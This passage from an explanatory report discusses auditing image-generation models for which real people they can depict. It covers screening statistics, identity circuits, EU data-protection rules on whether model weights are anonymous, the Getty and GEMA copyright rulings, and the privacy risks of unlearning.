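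Some researchers have begun to include internal checks. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), an erasure method based on sparse autoencoders, uses two internal scores to measure how its edits change the model's representations. Its main tests covered nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. A version for people would need to distinguish one face from similar ones, as Shivam and colleagues tried to do with Elon Musk's.

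### A million names

An auditor who wants to know which people a model can draw has to screen a long list of names, and the model will not be able to draw most of the people on it. Even when the test is good, most of the names it flags will therefore be false alarms.

Suppose the list has a million names, the model can draw 1 per cent of these people, and the test flags 90 per cent of those it can draw and clears 90 per cent of the rest. The test then flags 9,000 of the 10,000 people the model can draw, but also 99,000 of the 990,000 it can't. Only 8.3 per cent of the 108,000 flags are correct.

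The calculation is easier to extend when written as odds. Before the test, the odds that the model knows a random person on the list are 1 to 99. A flag is nine times as likely for a known person as for an unknown one, so it multiplies the odds by nine:

$$
\frac{P(\text{known}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{unknown}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}=\frac{1}{11}.
$$

A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, multiplies the odds by nine again, so they become 9 to 11. Both tests flag 8,100 known people and 9,900 unknown ones, which means 45 per cent of the names flagged by both belong to known people. However, requiring both tests to agree misses 19 per cent of the known people, whereas the first test alone missed 10 per cent.

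The improvement depends on the two tests making independent errors. If the second test wrongly flags half of the first test's false alarms instead of a tenth, 49,500 unknown people remain and only 14 per cent of the flags are right. Two tests based on generated faces would probably share many errors. A circuit test would use different information but could still share some errors with a face-based test. For example, both might respond to common name fragments, and researchers would probably calibrate both with ArcFace, whose accuracy varies across groups. The auditor can measure the overlap by running both tests on names for which she already knows the answer.

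This is also why benchmark accuracy figures don't carry over directly. On SDXL-Base, Alper and colleagues' classifier got 90 per cent of names right for the more famous half of their dataset, but half of the names in that test were real. The auditor could get closer to those conditions by starting with a list of people likely to be in the training data. If the model could draw 20 per cent of them, about 69 per cent of the people flagged by the first test alone would be people the model could draw.

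A circuit might also make screening faster. At the 1.7 seconds per image that Zheng reported for a distilled model, generating four images for each of a million names would take 79 days on one machine. If part of the circuit were in the text encoder, the auditor could run that part alone on every name and generate images only for the names it flags. Running that part is much faster than generating images. If it flagged 108,000 names, generating their images would take about nine days. She would miss anyone whose name wasn't flagged, and she would still have to look at the faces.

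### Personal data in the weights

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. A model whose weights contained no such information would count as anonymous, and the law would not apply to it. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, sets out when a model is anonymous.

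The board rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. It says that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if the developer never intended the model to produce it. For a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
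- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to

Regulators have to judge this case by case, considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the developer has to show with evidence that training data can't be extracted, for example through model inversion, which tries to reconstruct the data from the model.

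A model that draws a recognisable Jodie Foster whenever a prompt contains her name would probably fail the second condition, and its images would be enough to show this. A circuit would be more useful for the first condition, when the images no longer look like her but the network may still contain her face. Even then, finding a circuit might not settle the legal question, because if recovering the face took a research team several weeks, the developer could argue that nobody was reasonably likely to do it. That argument would be weaker for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and study for as long as they like.

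Whether a removal is genuine can therefore have legal consequences. According to the EDPB, a developer who trained a model unlawfully could still make it anonymous before anyone deploys it. If the developer can show that operating the model no longer involves personal data, the GDPR would not apply to that operation, and the unlawful training should not affect it. A developer who had only blocked the path from people's names to their faces might claim this benefit without having made the model anonymous. The board also expects regulators to check whether a company that deploys someone else's model has assessed the lawfulness of its training. An independent audit could form part of that assessment.

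### Copies in the weights

Copyright law, by contrast, protects a photograph of Foster as a work, and the person who can sue is the owner of the photo's rights, who usually isn't Foster. A copyright claim depends on whether the model contains or produces a copy of that photo, not on whether it can draw her in a new scene.

In November 2025, two courts considered whether model weights contain copies of copyrighted works. In London, Getty argued that importing Stable Diffusion into the UK infringed its copyright because making the weights there would have been an infringement. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, reports that the High Court rejected the claim because the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photos. In a passage quoted by Wiggin (2025), the judge found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" and described the weights as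 the product of learned patterns and features. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge accepted that there was evidence that Stability had trained the model on Getty's photos, probably in the United States. The ruling therefore distinguished training on a photo from storing a copy of it.

The Munich Regional Court ruled the other way a few days later, in a case about song lyrics in OpenAI's language models. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians and songwriters, had sued over lyrics by nine German authors. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court treated both the memorised lyrics in the model and the lyrics shown to users as reproductions. An exception for text and data mining covered the copies that OpenAI made to assemble its training data, but not the training itself.

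The two decisions applied different national laws to different kinds of models, and the evidence differed too. In Munich, the models had reproduced the lyrics almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The court accepted this as proof that the parameters contained the lyrics, according to Peterka Partners, so nobody had to locate them inside the network. In London, Getty had already dropped its claim about outputs.

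Internal evidence would therefore matter most when a model still stores a copy of a training image but its developer has stopped it from producing that copy. That evidence would come from research on copied training images, because an identity circuit shows only that a model has learned a person's likeness. Even if an audit proved that a model stores no photo of Foster, the model could still contain personal data about her.

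GEMA also made a claim based on personality rights, which protect a person's identity and reputation under German law. The court dismissed it, but Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains that the claim concerned altered lyrics attributed to the wrong authors. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a singer could object to a model that draws her face.

Neither decision is necessarily final. Getty was due to argue its case before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Also in November, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, Law360 reported in *AI Developers Get Warning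 Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That opinion concerns a model's output, so it does not resolve whether the weights are a copy.

### Missed people and misuse

A circuit test needs the model's weights. If a company offers a model only through its own service, an auditor would need the company's cooperation or the legal power to demand access. Even with an open model, she can test only the version she has, and the company may run a version with different training and filters on its own service.

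The circuit may also fail to respond to people whom the model can draw. If researchers found it with English names, it might miss someone whom the model learned mainly from Chinese captions, or under a stage name. Such gaps would be easy to overlook, because the search proposed for SDXL finds and tests the circuit on people whom the model draws well. A circuit that works for 45 of 50 film stars may work for a much smaller share of people whose likenesses are faint, and these are often the private individuals whom an audit should protect. An auditor should therefore estimate the miss rate separately for well-known and little-known people, and for different demographic groups.

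Alper and colleagues warn that someone could use their test to find people whose likenesses a model can produce and then make deepfakes of them, and they recommend using it only for audits. An identity circuit would add to this risk, because the knowledge that helps an auditor check that a person has been removed from a model could also help someone undo the removal.

Removing someone from a model can reveal who asked to be removed. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same two lead researchers, shows that comparing an edited model's weights with the original's can reveal which concepts the developer erased. The team tested this on objects and styles, but they point out that a developer may have removed a small group of people for privacy reasons. An auditor can limit the risk of her findings exposing people by publishing totals instead of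 names and by telling individuals only about themselves. She can't do much about exposure through removal once a developer has released both sets of weights.
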